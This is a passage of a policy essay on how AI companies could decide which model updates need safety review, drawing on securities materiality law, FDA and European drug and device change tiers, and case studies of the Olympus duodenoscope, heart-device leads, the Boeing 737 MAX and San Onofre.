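The classifier needs more specialized knowledge to apply this test than a judge needs to apply the original. Most people can imagine what a sensible investor cares about, but far fewer can imagine what a virologist would notice in a list of training data. A classifier without that knowledge needs to consult someone who has it.

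For a safety reviewer, the total mix is everything in the file from the last review, including test results, safeguards, known incidents and who is allowed to use the model. Suppose reviewers approved Tern on the understanding that only vetted companies would have access. Opening it to the public would alter the mix a great deal, even though the model is the same. The report that researchers had found a way around Claude Fable 5's filters probably altered the mix for that model too, because the filters were a large part of the case for selling it to everyone. Another report of the same method would add very little once reviewers had studied the method and accepted the risk.

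In *TSC*, the shareholders had the 34% figure in front of them when they voted. A result in another team's files isn't part of the reviewers' mix of information just because someone at the company knows it.

The choice between "might" and "would" also matters for AI companies. OpenAI's trigger, a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold, is close to the "might" that the Supreme Court rejected. Anthropic's "significantly more capable" is stricter. The Court worried that "might" would expose companies to heavy liability for trivial omissions and overwhelm readers with detail. Too much detail can also overwhelm a safety committee, but the liability concern doesn't apply to engineers who refer too many updates. "Might" is therefore a reasonable trigger for a short automated test, while the stricter wording makes more sense for committee review.

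### Probability times magnitude for one update

Suppose Tern's makers want to fine-tune it on virology papers so it can help hospital laboratories. They estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance that the update will enable someone to cause an outbreak that would not otherwise have happened, and that such an outbreak would kill 20,000 people. Multiplying the probability by the number of deaths gives an expected loss of two lives. In the same week, another team makes a change to how Tern lays out tables that has a 30% chance of garbling some of them for a day.

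A trigger based on probability alone would require review of the tables update but not the virology update. Including magnitude reverses their priority. If review prevented half of such outbreaks, reviewing the virology update would save one life on average, which is easily worth a few days' delay.

The 1 in 10,000 estimate is the weak point. If the true figure were one in a million, the expected loss would be 0.02 lives, and no test of the model could show which estimate was right. A team in a hurry will find reasons to prefer the smaller number. *Basic* helps here because the Court told judges to look for visible signs that a merger was likely and did not ask them to state a probability. For the virology update, the signs might be that the training papers describe how to make viruses spread more easily, that Tern's score on a virology test has risen since the last reviewed version, or that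 an outside expert has obtained a dangerous answer. People can check each of these signs, and a classifier could act on one of them without knowing the exact odds.

Multiplying probability by magnitude also has limits as a guide to what matters. The Supreme Court wrote of balancing the two but never set a threshold for materiality. An AI company would have to choose its own threshold, and it might reasonably give extra weight to a disaster that kills thousands at once. It should also consider the combined risk of its updates. One update with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an outbreak may seem tolerable, but 500 of them in a year would carry about a 5% chance of at least one outbreak.

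### Where the comparison fails

In securities law, share prices provide evidence of whether information mattered to investors. In *Basic*, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed courts to presume that investors rely on the market price, because the price reflects most public information. An investor who had never read Basic's denials could therefore still claim to have lost money because of them. Basic could try to rebut the presumption by showing that its statements had not affected the price. AI safety lacks such a check, because when a company skips a review and nothing goes wrong, nobody learns whether the update was safe or the company was lucky.

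The same presumption made it practical for thousands of shareholders to sue together, which gives companies a reason to take materiality seriously even when the SEC isn't investigating. These lawsuits also produce written decisions, so lawyers can consult decades of cases on what the vague word "material" means. SB 53, which private parties can't enforce, doesn't appear to have produced any rulings yet. AI companies could publish their own decisions about which updates needed review, with reasons. Outsiders could then compare those decisions, although a company's account of its own decision carries less weight than a court ruling.

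Disclosure is also a much lighter requirement than approval. A company that announces merger talks can continue them, and investors make up their own minds. A safety trigger stops a release until somebody agrees to it, so each needless referral is more burdensome than a needless sentence in a filing. Four business days after the event is a reasonable deadline for reporting a cyberattack or an AI incident, but it would be too late for reviewing a decision to publish a model's weights.

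The largest difference is that a court can repair an investor's loss with money. Basic's former shareholders said they had sold too cheaply, and a payment can make up for that even after years of argument about whether the talks were material. Nobody can compensate the people killed in an outbreak, and the company responsible might not have enough money to pay their families. A classifier at an AI company must decide before the release, with less evidence than a court would have, and should send an update to review on a smaller chance of severe harm than would count as material to an investor.

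## How drug and device regulators sort changes into tiers

A drug company that changes how it makes an approved medicine has to classify the change before selling the result, just as an AI company has to classify an update. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts these changes into tiers by how much harm they could do, and only those in the top tier have to wait for approval. European regulators do much the same. For medical devices that contain AI, the FDA will approve some updates before the company makes them, if it commits to the tests each update must pass.

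### Three tiers and a test of potential harm

The American tiers are in a regulation known as 21 CFR 314.70. Its present form dates from FDA's *Supplements and Other Changes to an Approved Application* (2004), which carried out a 1997 law. The current text is in eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations. (An NDA is an application to sell a new drug.)

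A company must tell the FDA about every change to a condition established in a drug's approval. How it does so depends on the change's "potential to have an adverse effect" on the drug's identity, strength, purity or quality, where these matter for safety or effectiveness.

- If the potential is "substantial", the change is major, and the company needs approval before it sells any of the drug made that way.
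- If the potential is "moderate", the company must notify the FDA and usually wait 30 days.
- If the potential is "minimal", the company can go ahead and describe the change in its next annual report.

"Substantial" and "moderate" are no more precise than "material" in securities law, but the regulation also lists examples for each tier. These examples, which include changes to sterilisation, containers and equipment, settle many common cases.

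| Change | Tier | When sales can start |
|---|---|---|
| A different method of sterilisation | Major | After approval |
| A syringe in place of a vial, if this may affect impurities | Major | After approval |
| A new container or seal that doesn't affect the drug's quality and isn't on another list | Moderate | 30 days after the FDA receives the notice |
| A new bottle shape for the same amount of a nonsterile liquid | Moderate, with immediate effect | When the FDA receives the notice |
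| A new bottle shape for the same number of nonsterile tablets | Minor | At once |
| For a protein drug, equipment of a different design that leaves the process unchanged | Moderate | 30 days after the FDA receives the notice |
| Replacement equipment with the same design and operating principles | Minor | At once |

The FDA puts container changes in every tier, so calling something a container change doesn't determine how the agency will treat it. "Prompt change" would be an equally poor category for AI. A prompt edit that makes Tern use shorter paragraphs is minor, like a new bottle shape, but one that tells it to match the tone of hateful posts could change what every user receives.

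The tier depends on a change's *potential* for harm, which a company can judge from the kind of change before it has any results. A new sterilisation method counts as a major change even if every batch turns out to be sterile. OpenAI's trigger for incremental updates depends on test results, so it can't be applied this early. A list for AI could put all training on virology papers in the top tier, whatever effect the engineers expect.

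The company must also assess the effects of every manufacturing change, even a minor one, before it sells the drug. The tiers determine who sees the results and when. OpenAI's framework uses one trigger for both testing and review, so an update that doesn't meet the trigger may get neither.

The regulation also treats tightening and loosening differently. A company can add a test to a drug's specification, or strengthen a warning on its label, as soon as the FDA receives the notice. Loosening a specification is usually a major change. Similarly, Tern's makers could add a filter immediately but would need approval to remove one. They would still have to check the new filter, because a chatbot that refuses too much can also hurt people. In an August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the FDA counts excessive refusals as a failure and treats sending every patient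 to the emergency department as a harm, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

### Thirty days to object

For a moderate change, the company sends the FDA a full explanation and its test data. Within 30 days, the FDA can reply that the change is major or that information is missing, and either reply stops the company from selling the changed drug. If the FDA doesn't reply in that time, the company can start selling the changed drug while the review continues. If the FDA later rejects the change, it can order the company to stop distributing the drug.

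This gives someone outside the company a chance to correct its classification before the change reaches patients, without letting a slow regulator hold up every change. But an overworked regulator may let a bad change through because nobody read the file in time.

Major changes take longer. Under its agreements with the drug industry, the FDA aims to decide on 90% of the manufacturing changes that need prior approval within four months. A company can ask for a faster review if public health requires it, or if delay would cause the company "extraordinary hardship".

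Thirty days would be too long for most AI updates. If Tern's makers shipped an update every week, about four would be waiting at any time, and each would take effect on a model that had changed several times since they tested the update. A few days would suit routine updates better. Publishing Tern's weights is rare and irreversible, so a month's wait seems reasonable in that case, and the regulator's silence shouldn't count as permission.

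The annual report would also be useful for AI, for example to OpenAI's safety committee. It lists all the minor changes, with the date and a full description of each, the test data, and a statement that the company has assessed the effects. A year is too long between reports for a product that changes weekly, but a monthly list would take little extra work if engineers already kept a log.

This tier's weakness is that the company alone decides that a change is minor, and the FDA may not hear about it for a year. Device makers also classify their own changes, and some have put serious ones in too low a tier.

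### The European default

The European Union calls changes to an approved medicine "variations". MedPath's *European Commission Publishes New Variations Guidelines to Streamline Drug Lifecycle Management* summarises the three main types: Type IA changes are minor ones with minimal impact, Type IB changes are minor ones that require notification, and Type II changes are major, such as approval for a new disease. The amended regulation has applied since January 2025, and new guidelines on sorting changes have applied since 15 January 2026, according to EMA's *Guidance on the application of the revised variations framework*. (EMA is the European Medicines Agency.)

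A company can make a Type IA change first and report it afterwards. Efor's *Post-Marketing Authorisation Variations* explains that companies now report most of these changes in an annual update instead of separately. For a Type IB change, the company notifies the regulator and waits 30 days in case it objects, much as it would for a moderate change in the United States. A Type II change needs approval, and the standard assessment takes 60 days, not counting pauses while the company answers questions.

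The European and American systems differ most in how they treat unlisted changes. In the United States, the company applies the general test of potential harm and picks a tier. In the EU, an unlisted change is Type IB by default, but the regulator can move it up to Type II if it may significantly affect the medicine's quality, safety or efficacy. A company can also ask the regulators to classify such a change before submitting it. HMA, the network of national medicines agencies, provides a template for their answer in its *Guidance on the application of the revised variations framework*. Each answer can then guide other companies with the same question.

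AI companies need a default for unlisted changes even more than drug companies do, because their products gain new kinds of features so often. A list written in 2023 might have covered new models and fine-tuning but not memory, or agents that spend a customer's money. Under OpenAI's framework, a change that doesn't fit the description of a covered deployment gets no review by default. Under a European-style default, it would go to someone outside the product team who could object.

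Making the top tier the default would be safer for any single change, but it would encourage teams to describe new features as versions of old ones, since an honest description would bring months of delay. A middle-tier default gives them less reason to do this.

### Agreeing on a change in advance

Under the American regulation, a company that knows it will make the same kind of change repeatedly can submit a protocol, usually called a comparability protocol, that specifies the tests for that kind of change and the results it must achieve. The FDA has to approve the protocol as a major change. After that, the changes it covers may move to a lower tier.

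Suppose a company expects to buy glass vials from several new suppliers. It could propose a protocol in which it stores three batches of the drug in each supplier's vials for six months and measures the impurities. If the FDA agreed to the method and the impurity limit, the company might only have to list a new supplier in its annual report, provided that supplier's vials passed. The regulation allows this lower tier because using the protocol "reduces the potential risk of an adverse effect". The risk of a change therefore depends partly on how the company has committed to carry it out.

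The EU has a similar mechanism, the post-approval change management protocol. Freyr's *EMA New EC Variations Guidelines Now in Full Effect* reports that the new guidelines make greater use of it and introduce a "product lifecycle management" document that records which changes the company and regulator have agreed on.

Both ideas appear in Q12, a guideline adopted in 2019 by the International Council for Harmonisation, where regulators and drug companies agree on common technical standards. Q12's main contribution is the concept of "established conditions", the parts of an approved application that are necessary to assure the drug's quality. These are legally binding, and the company must go to the regulator to change one. It can manage other changes through its own quality system.

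Under Q12, the number of established conditions depends on how well the company understands its process. A company that knows little about how factors such as temperature, mixing speed and raw materials affect the drug has to list many of them, because any might matter. One that has studied the process can list only those that do. If it can also measure the product reliably at each stage, it can rely mostly on those measurements and list even fewer factors.

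By this logic, AI companies should have long lists of established conditions. They don't understand well how training choices affect behaviour, as the experiments with insecure code showed, and their measurements of the finished model miss a lot. Tern's list might include its sources of training data, its reward signals, its system prompt and the people who have access. With a list like this, OpenAI would have had to give notice of its decision to train GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up ratings, even though the measured results looked good. A company could shorten its list by showing that a particular setting makes no difference to safety.

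### What an AI device's change plan contains

In December 2022 Congress passed a law giving the FDA explicit power to approve "predetermined change control plans" for medical devices. A company with an approved plan can update its device without a new application for each change the plan covers (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), explains how companies can write these plans for devices that contain AI. The agency reissued it in August 2025.

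A plan has three parts:

- The *description of modifications* lists the changes the company intends to make, how often it will make them, whether software will apply them automatically, and whether every device will get the same update.
- The *modification protocol* sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It includes pass marks fixed in advance, and keeps test data separate from training data.
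- The *impact assessment* covers the risks and benefits of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect.

The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the last modified version, to catch gradual drift as well as sudden changes. If a version fails because of the change itself, the company has to record the failure and not release that version.

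A plan can't change a device's intended use, and in general it shouldn't change the patients or conditions the device is for. The FDA wants a plan to cover a small number of specific changes that the company can test. Changing the plan usually requires a new application, and a company that departs from it may be selling the device illegally.

The guidance illustrates these limits with hypothetical devices. One helps doctors assess photographs of skin lesions, and its plan lets the company add smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum standard. A version for patients to use would need a new application, even though it would analyse lesions in the same way, because the plan did not cover the risks of use by patients. Opening Tern to teenagers is a similar change, and a capability threshold would miss both. In another example, a company retrains ventilator software as planned but has to judge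 the results against a different reference standard. That update also needs a new application, because the company must follow the plan's method as well as meet its goal.

An update to Fibresolve shows how a plan works in practice. Fibresolve is software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same pass marks for overall accuracy as the original, and no patient appeared in both the training and test data. The company also checked that the new version was no worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients.

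The fixed pass marks keep overall accuracy from falling below the original standard, however many updates follow. Comparing each update with the previous version protects particular groups less, because small losses for one group could add up over successive updates. The FDA's advice to also compare updates with the original device is therefore worth following for every group.

### Few devices have plans so far

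*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. Only 28 of them (16.7%) had a change control plan, and 15 of those were in radiology. The FDA published its final guidance on these plans in December 2024, so uptake may have risen since.

Even with good guidance, a plan is worthwhile only for a company that already knows what it will want to change. The count also doesn't show how many updates companies have made under their plans or how much time the plans saved. The FDA does not appear to publish separate review times for plans.

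*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls the plan "the standout" of the FDA's system for AI devices because it sets the limits of acceptable change in advance, so the agency doesn't have to review every modification. That seems right for a device with one job and a clear measure of success.

### A change plan for a chatbot

Suppose Tern's makers want to retrain it every month to improve its writing. Their plan could allow this if each new version scores within two points of the last fully reviewed version on hidden tests of virology and hacking, and flatters users no more than that version did. The plan would exclude new tools and new groups of users. An update that passed could go out the same day, and one that failed would go to the safety committee.

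Under the EU's code of practice for AI models, the company chooses the conditions that would undermine its own safety case, but the FDA has to approve a company's pass marks before the company can rely on them. This makes it much harder for a company to use weak pass marks.

How the tests are marked needs as much attention as the pass marks. AI companies often use one language model, called a judge, to grade another's answers. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance on plans sets no standard for validating judges. It also cites early evidence, partly from preprints, that judges from different model families share errors. A developer that used one judge to choose an update and a related one to approve it could repeat OpenAI's mistake with GPT-4o, which was to use users' ratings to help both train and test the model. The paper proposes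 an independent clinical evaluation of any change a judge has selected, and a chatbot's plan could require people to check a sample of the judge's marks.

### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Most manufacturing changes are meant to leave the drug unchanged. The company has a fixed specification and validated tests, so a laboratory can measure whether a tablet made on the new machine contains the right amount of the right substance. But an AI company usually updates a model to change how it behaves. Tern's makers can test whether the new version still refuses to help with nerve agents, but they can't require it to match the old version in every way, because then the update would have no purpose.

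Models also gain abilities that nobody planned. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a hospital monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The company retrains it under an approved plan, and its accuracy stays the same, but the company notices that the monitor can now predict instability. The company wants to advertise this ability, but it needs a new application to do so because the plan contained no tests for predictions.

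The system works in that example because the company noticed the ability and had a commercial reason to mention it. Tern's makers might not notice that an update had made the model better at designing toxins, and they would not want to advertise it if they did. A pre-agreed plan for a general-purpose model therefore needs broad tests for dangerous abilities, including ones the update was not meant to affect. Even those tests will miss some abilities, so reviewers should be able to suspend the plan when outsiders discover one.

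The limit on intended use also restricts a chatbot less. A lung scanner that starts giving diet advice is plainly outside its intended use, but people use Tern for almost anything. Its makers would have to set the limits by listing things Tern must not do or people it must not reach.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes how the FDA's August discussion paper deals with devices that can change through their models, prompts or guardrails. The options range from the manufacturer keeping an internal record of a change to getting the FDA's permission first. A device can also change without any action by its manufacturer. If a hospital product runs on Tern, an update by Tern's makers could alter the advice that patients receive, and the product's manufacturer might not know. The FDA asked how manufacturers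 should detect such updates. It also suggested a voluntary, confidential file in which, Innolitics notes, model developers could commit to giving notice of updates.

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies get devices through FDA review, strongly favours this because monitoring can catch failures that no earlier study would predict. That argument is good for a tool whose mistakes doctors can count and correct, but much weaker for a model that might help someone cause an outbreak, where the first failure could kill thousands of people, or for published weights, which the company can't recall.

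FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* makes clear that the discussion paper changes no policy. The paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Regulators also have very little experience to draw on. MedTech Dive reported after the paper came out that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics identifies a generative AI device that the FDA cleared in December 2025, but describes it as a conversational layer over a fixed protocol, under a clinician's supervision.

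## When the maker judges its own change: devices, aircraft and reactors

Under the drug rules, the company that wants to make a change also picks the change's tier. Makers of medical devices and aircraft, and owners of nuclear plants, have similar discretion. Most of their judgments attract no attention because nothing goes wrong afterwards. The four cases below are exceptions, though in two of them the maker's classification may not have been the main cause of what went wrong.

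### A scope with a sealed channel

Doctors pass a duodenoscope, a flexible tube with a camera, through a patient's mouth to treat blocked bile ducts. Hospital staff have to clean the scope between patients. A wire moves a small lever at the tip, which steers the doctor's instruments. In older models, the wire ran through an open channel that staff had to flush. In 2010, Olympus began selling the TJF-Q180V, a redesigned scope with a sealed channel, in the United States.

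Scopes like this reach the American market through "510(k) clearance", in which the FDA checks that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. After that, the maker needs a new clearance for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". The maker applies this test first, and if it decides that a change doesn't need clearance, it can start selling the changed device. Olympus decided that the sealed channel didn't need a new clearance.

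The FDA disagreed but did not ask for an application until 2014. By then the scope had been linked to infections, including some in Europe in 2012 and 2013. Fluid from patients could leak past the seal into a space that staff could no longer clean. In January 2016 the FDA cleared a version with a tighter seal. A US Senate staff report that month linked duodenoscopes with sealed channels to at least 250 infections worldwide, many of them resistant to antibiotics.

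Olympus said it had followed the FDA's guidance on when a change needs a new clearance. Its engineers could plausibly have believed this, since a sealed channel is one less thing to clean. But a change needs a new clearance if it could significantly affect safety, for better or worse, so if the engineers thought the seal made the scope much safer, they had a reason to apply.

An earlier application might not have prevented the infections, because the FDA would have compared the scope mainly with older ones, and other makers' duodenoscopes also spread infections. The FDA's *Use Duodenoscopes with Innovative Designs to Enhance Safety* describes the design of duodenoscopes generally as a key reason they are hard to clean. It also reports that Olympus recalled the scope over deteriorating adhesive and offered hospitals a newer model for free.

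Olympus eventually pleaded guilty to three criminal counts and paid an $80 million fine. According to an FDA statement, the case concerned its failure to report the European infections adequately. The fine was not for selling the scope without a clearance, so it would do little to deter another company from doing the same.

### Heart devices, fifty changes later

Riskier devices, such as pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, need a full "premarket approval" based on clinical data. To change one afterwards, the maker usually files a supplement to the original approval, and the type of supplement depends on how serious the change is. Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices*, counted 10,776 supplements to 373 devices that the FDA first approved between 2008 and 2019.

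| Type of supplement | Typical change | Share of all supplements |
|---|---|---|
| Panel-track | A new use, or some major redesigns | 1.2% |
| 180-day | A major change to design or labelling | 16.7% |
| Real-time | A minor design change | 11.5% |
| Special | A label change that improves safety | 3.3% |
| 30-day notice | A manufacturing change | 67.3% |

Only the panel-track type always requires clinical data. The maker proposes a route, but the FDA can reject it, and most design changes need FDA approval, so unlike Olympus, the maker doesn't classify its change alone.

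Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim (2014), in *FDA approval of cardiac implantable electronic devices*, found that between 1979 and 2012 the FDA approved 77 original applications for implanted heart devices and 5,829 supplements to them. The median was 50 supplements per original, and the mean was about 76 because a few devices had a great many. In 37% of the supplements, the maker changed the device's design. Rome and colleagues also examined 64 of the 180-day supplements from 2010 to 2012, a type that often involves significant redesign, and found new clinical data in only 15.

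Two defibrillator leads, the wires that connect the device to the heart, show what can go wrong. Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis lead reached patients through a 180-day supplement, and St. Jude Medical's Riata lead through a real-time supplement, the route for minor design changes. Both belonged to product families that the FDA first approved in the mid-1990s, and each family had at least 80 supplements by 2012. Fidelis leads tended to fracture, and the wires inside Riata leads could wear through their insulation. Medtronic recalled Fidelis in 2007 and St. Jude recalled Riata in 2011, after doctors had implanted the leads in hundreds of thousands of people. Dubin and colleagues report that the two leads were linked to multiple deaths.

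Medtronic argued in court that the FDA had approved its lead, and in 2010 a federal appeals court accepted that this approval blocked the patients' claims under state law. The approval protected Medtronic even though it had come through a supplement and not a new application. There is also a good argument for the supplement route. Rome said in Harvard Medical School's *New study by HMS student evaluates FDA approval of cardiac devices* that it lets makers update devices faster, so patients benefit sooner from useful technology. Requiring a clinical trial for each of 50 changes would have kept many improvements from patients for years.

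The FDA saw each of these changes, but mostly one at a time. Cumulative drift occurred despite outside review, which suggests that a reviewer's independence doesn't help much if the reviewer sees only the latest change.

Dubin and colleagues found that each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. This doesn't prove that the changes caused the recalls, since a widely used device may get more updates and also have more of its faults discovered. The study found no separate link between panel-track supplements and recalls, perhaps because the clinical data revealed problems. But there were only 132 panel-track supplements, so a modest effect would have been hard to detect.

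More worryingly, makers and the FDA handled 61% of design changes as real-time supplements, which implies that they considered most of them minor, yet faulty design was the most common cause of recalls. It accounted for 23 of the 43 recalls in the most serious class. Most of those changes may really have been minor, but checking would require tracing each recall to the change that caused it, and the FDA's public database rarely gives enough detail to do that.

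### The 737 MAX and the word "new"

Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more efficient Airbus. The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, the NG, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up. This made the nose pitch up in certain steep, fast turns. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The software relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

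Separate groups within the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made two decisions about the MAX. One group decided whether the aircraft met safety standards. The other, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, compared it with the NG and decided how much extra training an NG pilot would need, on a scale from Level A to Level E. Pilots could do Level B training on a tablet in a few hours, but Level D generally meant a session in a full flight simulator, a machine that costs millions of dollars.

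Airlines that already flew the NG would save a great deal if their pilots needed only Level B, which gave them a reason to buy the MAX instead of an Airbus. Boeing therefore made Level B a design objective. A statement of facts that Boeing agreed with the US Department of Justice in January 2021 quotes a technical pilot who shared responsibility for telling the training group about changes to the aircraft. He wrote in 2014 that if Boeing lost Level B, the blame would land "squarely on my shoulders", and he put the cost to Boeing at tens of millions of dollars.

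The classification of MCAS dates from May 2013, when Boeing employees met to discuss what to call it. According to the minutes, if they emphasised that MCAS was a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to "speed trim", an existing system, and to keep using the name MCAS internally. An authorized representative, a Boeing employee who does certification work on the FAA's behalf, agreed to the plan when they consulted him or her. These details come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote. An entry in Boeing's tracking database, also from May 2013, gave the reason as "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost".

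The description was technically true, since the FAA itself has said that MCAS is part of the speed trim system. But being part of an older system had little bearing on whether MCAS could do something dangerous that the older system couldn't. OpenAI's statement that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" had a similar weakness, because it classified the model without describing how it differed from GPT-4o.

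In 2015 Boeing told the training group that MCAS could activate only in a high-speed turn, at roughly 0.6 to 0.8 times the speed of sound. Boeing later extended the speed range down to 0.2, which covered nearly all normal flight, including the minutes around take-off and landing. It told the FAA staff who judged airworthiness about this expansion but did not tell the training group. On 30 March 2016, hours after senior managers approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

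In August 2016 the training group provisionally chose Level B. The technical pilot noted that this approval assumed "no significant systems changes to the airplane". Three months later he noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator, and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". According to the statement of facts, neither of them corrected the group's understanding. The pilot instead reminded the group to delete MCAS from its report, saying that the system worked far outside normal flight. The group published the report in July 2017 with Level B and no mention of MCAS.

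On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed near Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157. In both cases a sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. American regulators grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash. In January 2020 Boeing agreed to support simulator training for pilots before they flew the MAX again, according to Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*.

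In September 2020 Boeing told the House committee that it had never hidden MCAS, since its employees had repeatedly named the system to regulators and called it "new". The committee replied that the dispute was about how Boeing had described the system. Outside investigators' findings supported the committee. An international panel of aviation authorities found that information about MCAS had reached "disconnected groups" in fragments, and thought the FAA would probably have demanded a closer study if its technical staff had known the details. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that MCAS got little attention in certification because Boeing had presented it as a modification to speed trim.

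Boeing also defended itself by blaming the deception on two former employees, as Inside Defense reported when the company settled with the Justice Department. In 2022 a jury acquitted one of them, the former chief technical pilot, of fraud, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had kept him in the dark. The acquittal makes it harder to blame the failure on one or two dishonest people, and the House committee's evidence also points to a wider problem. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing didn't tell the FAA. Engineers later raised concerns about the single sensor, but Boeing didn't pass these on either, and no rule specifically required it to. The chief engineer who approved MCAS told the committee that he hadn't known it relied on one sensor.

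Under the 2021 settlement, Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion. The US Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) records that Boeing later broke the terms by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge in return for a further $243.6 million penalty, $444.5 million for the families of the dead, and at least $455 million of spending on safety and compliance.

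### San Onofre and the eight questions

The San Onofre nuclear plant in California had two working reactors, each with two steam generators. In a steam generator, hot radioactive water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils clean water outside them. In 2010 and 2011, the plant's operator, Southern California Edison, installed new generators made by Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. It did so without a licence amendment, which would have required a safety review by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and given the public a chance to request a hearing.

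A regulation called 10 CFR 50.59 lets a nuclear plant make many kinds of change without approval, provided that the answer to each of eight questions is no. The questions are about how the changed plant compares with its safety analysis report, the document that sets out which accidents the plant can withstand and why.

- Four questions ask about more than a "minimal" increase in a known risk: how often an accident happens, how likely safety equipment is to malfunction, and how bad the consequences of each would be.
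- Two ask whether the change could cause an accident of a new type, or a malfunction with a new result.
- One asks whether it would exceed or alter a design limit on a barrier that holds in radioactive material.
- One asks whether the company has departed from the calculation methods in the report.

If the answer to any question is yes, the plant needs an amendment. Deciding what counts as "minimal" still takes judgment, but these questions are much more specific than asking whether a change is "significant". The question about methods stops a company from making a change look safe by calculating the risk in a new way. An AI company could adopt a similar rule and send an update to review whenever the team has changed the safety tests as well as the model.

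The rule is weaker in its choice of reference version. It compares each change with the company's most recently updated safety report, so each accepted change becomes part of the reference for the next. Industry guidance endorsed by the NRC treats an increase in radiation dose as minimal if it uses up no more than a tenth of the remaining margin below the regulatory limit. Seven such changes could use up just over half of the original margin (1 − 0.9⁷ = 52%), though the guidance also caps the total dose.

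On 31 January 2012, one of the new generators in Unit 3 began to leak. Edison shut the reactor down and found that more than 100 tubes had worn against each other. NRC inspectors reported that eight tubes failed pressure tests after less than one operating cycle. The radiation dose to any member of the public was about one two-millionth of the annual limit. But Edison never restarted either reactor, and in June 2013 it announced it would close them for good.

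The technical cause was a design error. The designers' model underestimated how harsh conditions inside the generators would be, and the tubes vibrated. This error also undermined the classification, because one of the eight questions is whether a change makes a known accident, such as a burst tube, more likely. Engineers whose model predicts little vibration will answer no in good faith. A maker's judgment about whether a change needs review usually rests on the same analysis that the review would check.

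Edison argued that it had followed the rule, and the NRC at first agreed. Electricity Forum's *Southern California Edison receives nuclear inspection report* says NRC inspectors found in 2012 that the design changes had gone through the proper 50.59 review and were common in replacement generators.

The NRC's inspector general was more critical. The office's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) examined whether Edison had needed an amendment and whether a review could have found the problem. The inquiry found that inspectors had missed a chance to notice the design changes in 2009, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*. Utility Dive reports that a former NRC official told the inquiry an amendment review might have discovered the flaw.

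In *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*, NRC staff (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015) called the 50.59 issues "tangential" to the technical cause. They stressed that the rule determines only whether the NRC must review a change, and that a plant has to meet every other safety requirement either way. The violation they cited against Edison was failing to check the generators' design properly.

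The staff had an interest in this conclusion, since the inspector general was criticising their oversight, but they may well be right. Reviewers would have found the error only if they had questioned the designers' model of water and steam, and nobody knows whether they would have. San Onofre is therefore weak evidence that self-classification is dangerous, but better evidence that skipping review can leave the company worse off, since it avoided a licensing process and then lost two reactors.

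### How often do makers get it right?

These cases are famous because they ended badly, so they can't show how often makers misclassify changes. Independent experts could measure this by reclassifying a random sample of past decisions. Nuclear plants would be a good place to do this because, under 50.59, they must keep written evaluations and send the NRC summaries at least every two years, and NRC inspectors periodically check a sample. The records go back decades, but the NRC does not appear to have published an overall error rate.

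Of the 373 devices that Dubin and colleagues studied, 74% had no recall during the study period, and only 20 had one in the most serious class. This is mildly reassuring, given that makers changed the typical device two or three times a year. But some faults never lead to a recall, and many recalls have nothing to do with a change.

Aviation also gives some support to delegation. Authorized representatives had done certification work for the FAA for many years before the MAX, and the House committee, though critical of Boeing, acknowledged significant advances in airline safety over the previous two decades. Better engines, training and air traffic control probably deserve much of the credit, but delegation was at least compatible with a very good safety record.

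The practical case for letting makers judge their own changes is stronger than the statistical one. Two thirds of device supplements concern manufacturing, and a nuclear plant makes many changes over its life, so a regulator that had to approve them all would have less time for the few that matter. It could hire more experts, but they would still need the maker to tell them what had changed.

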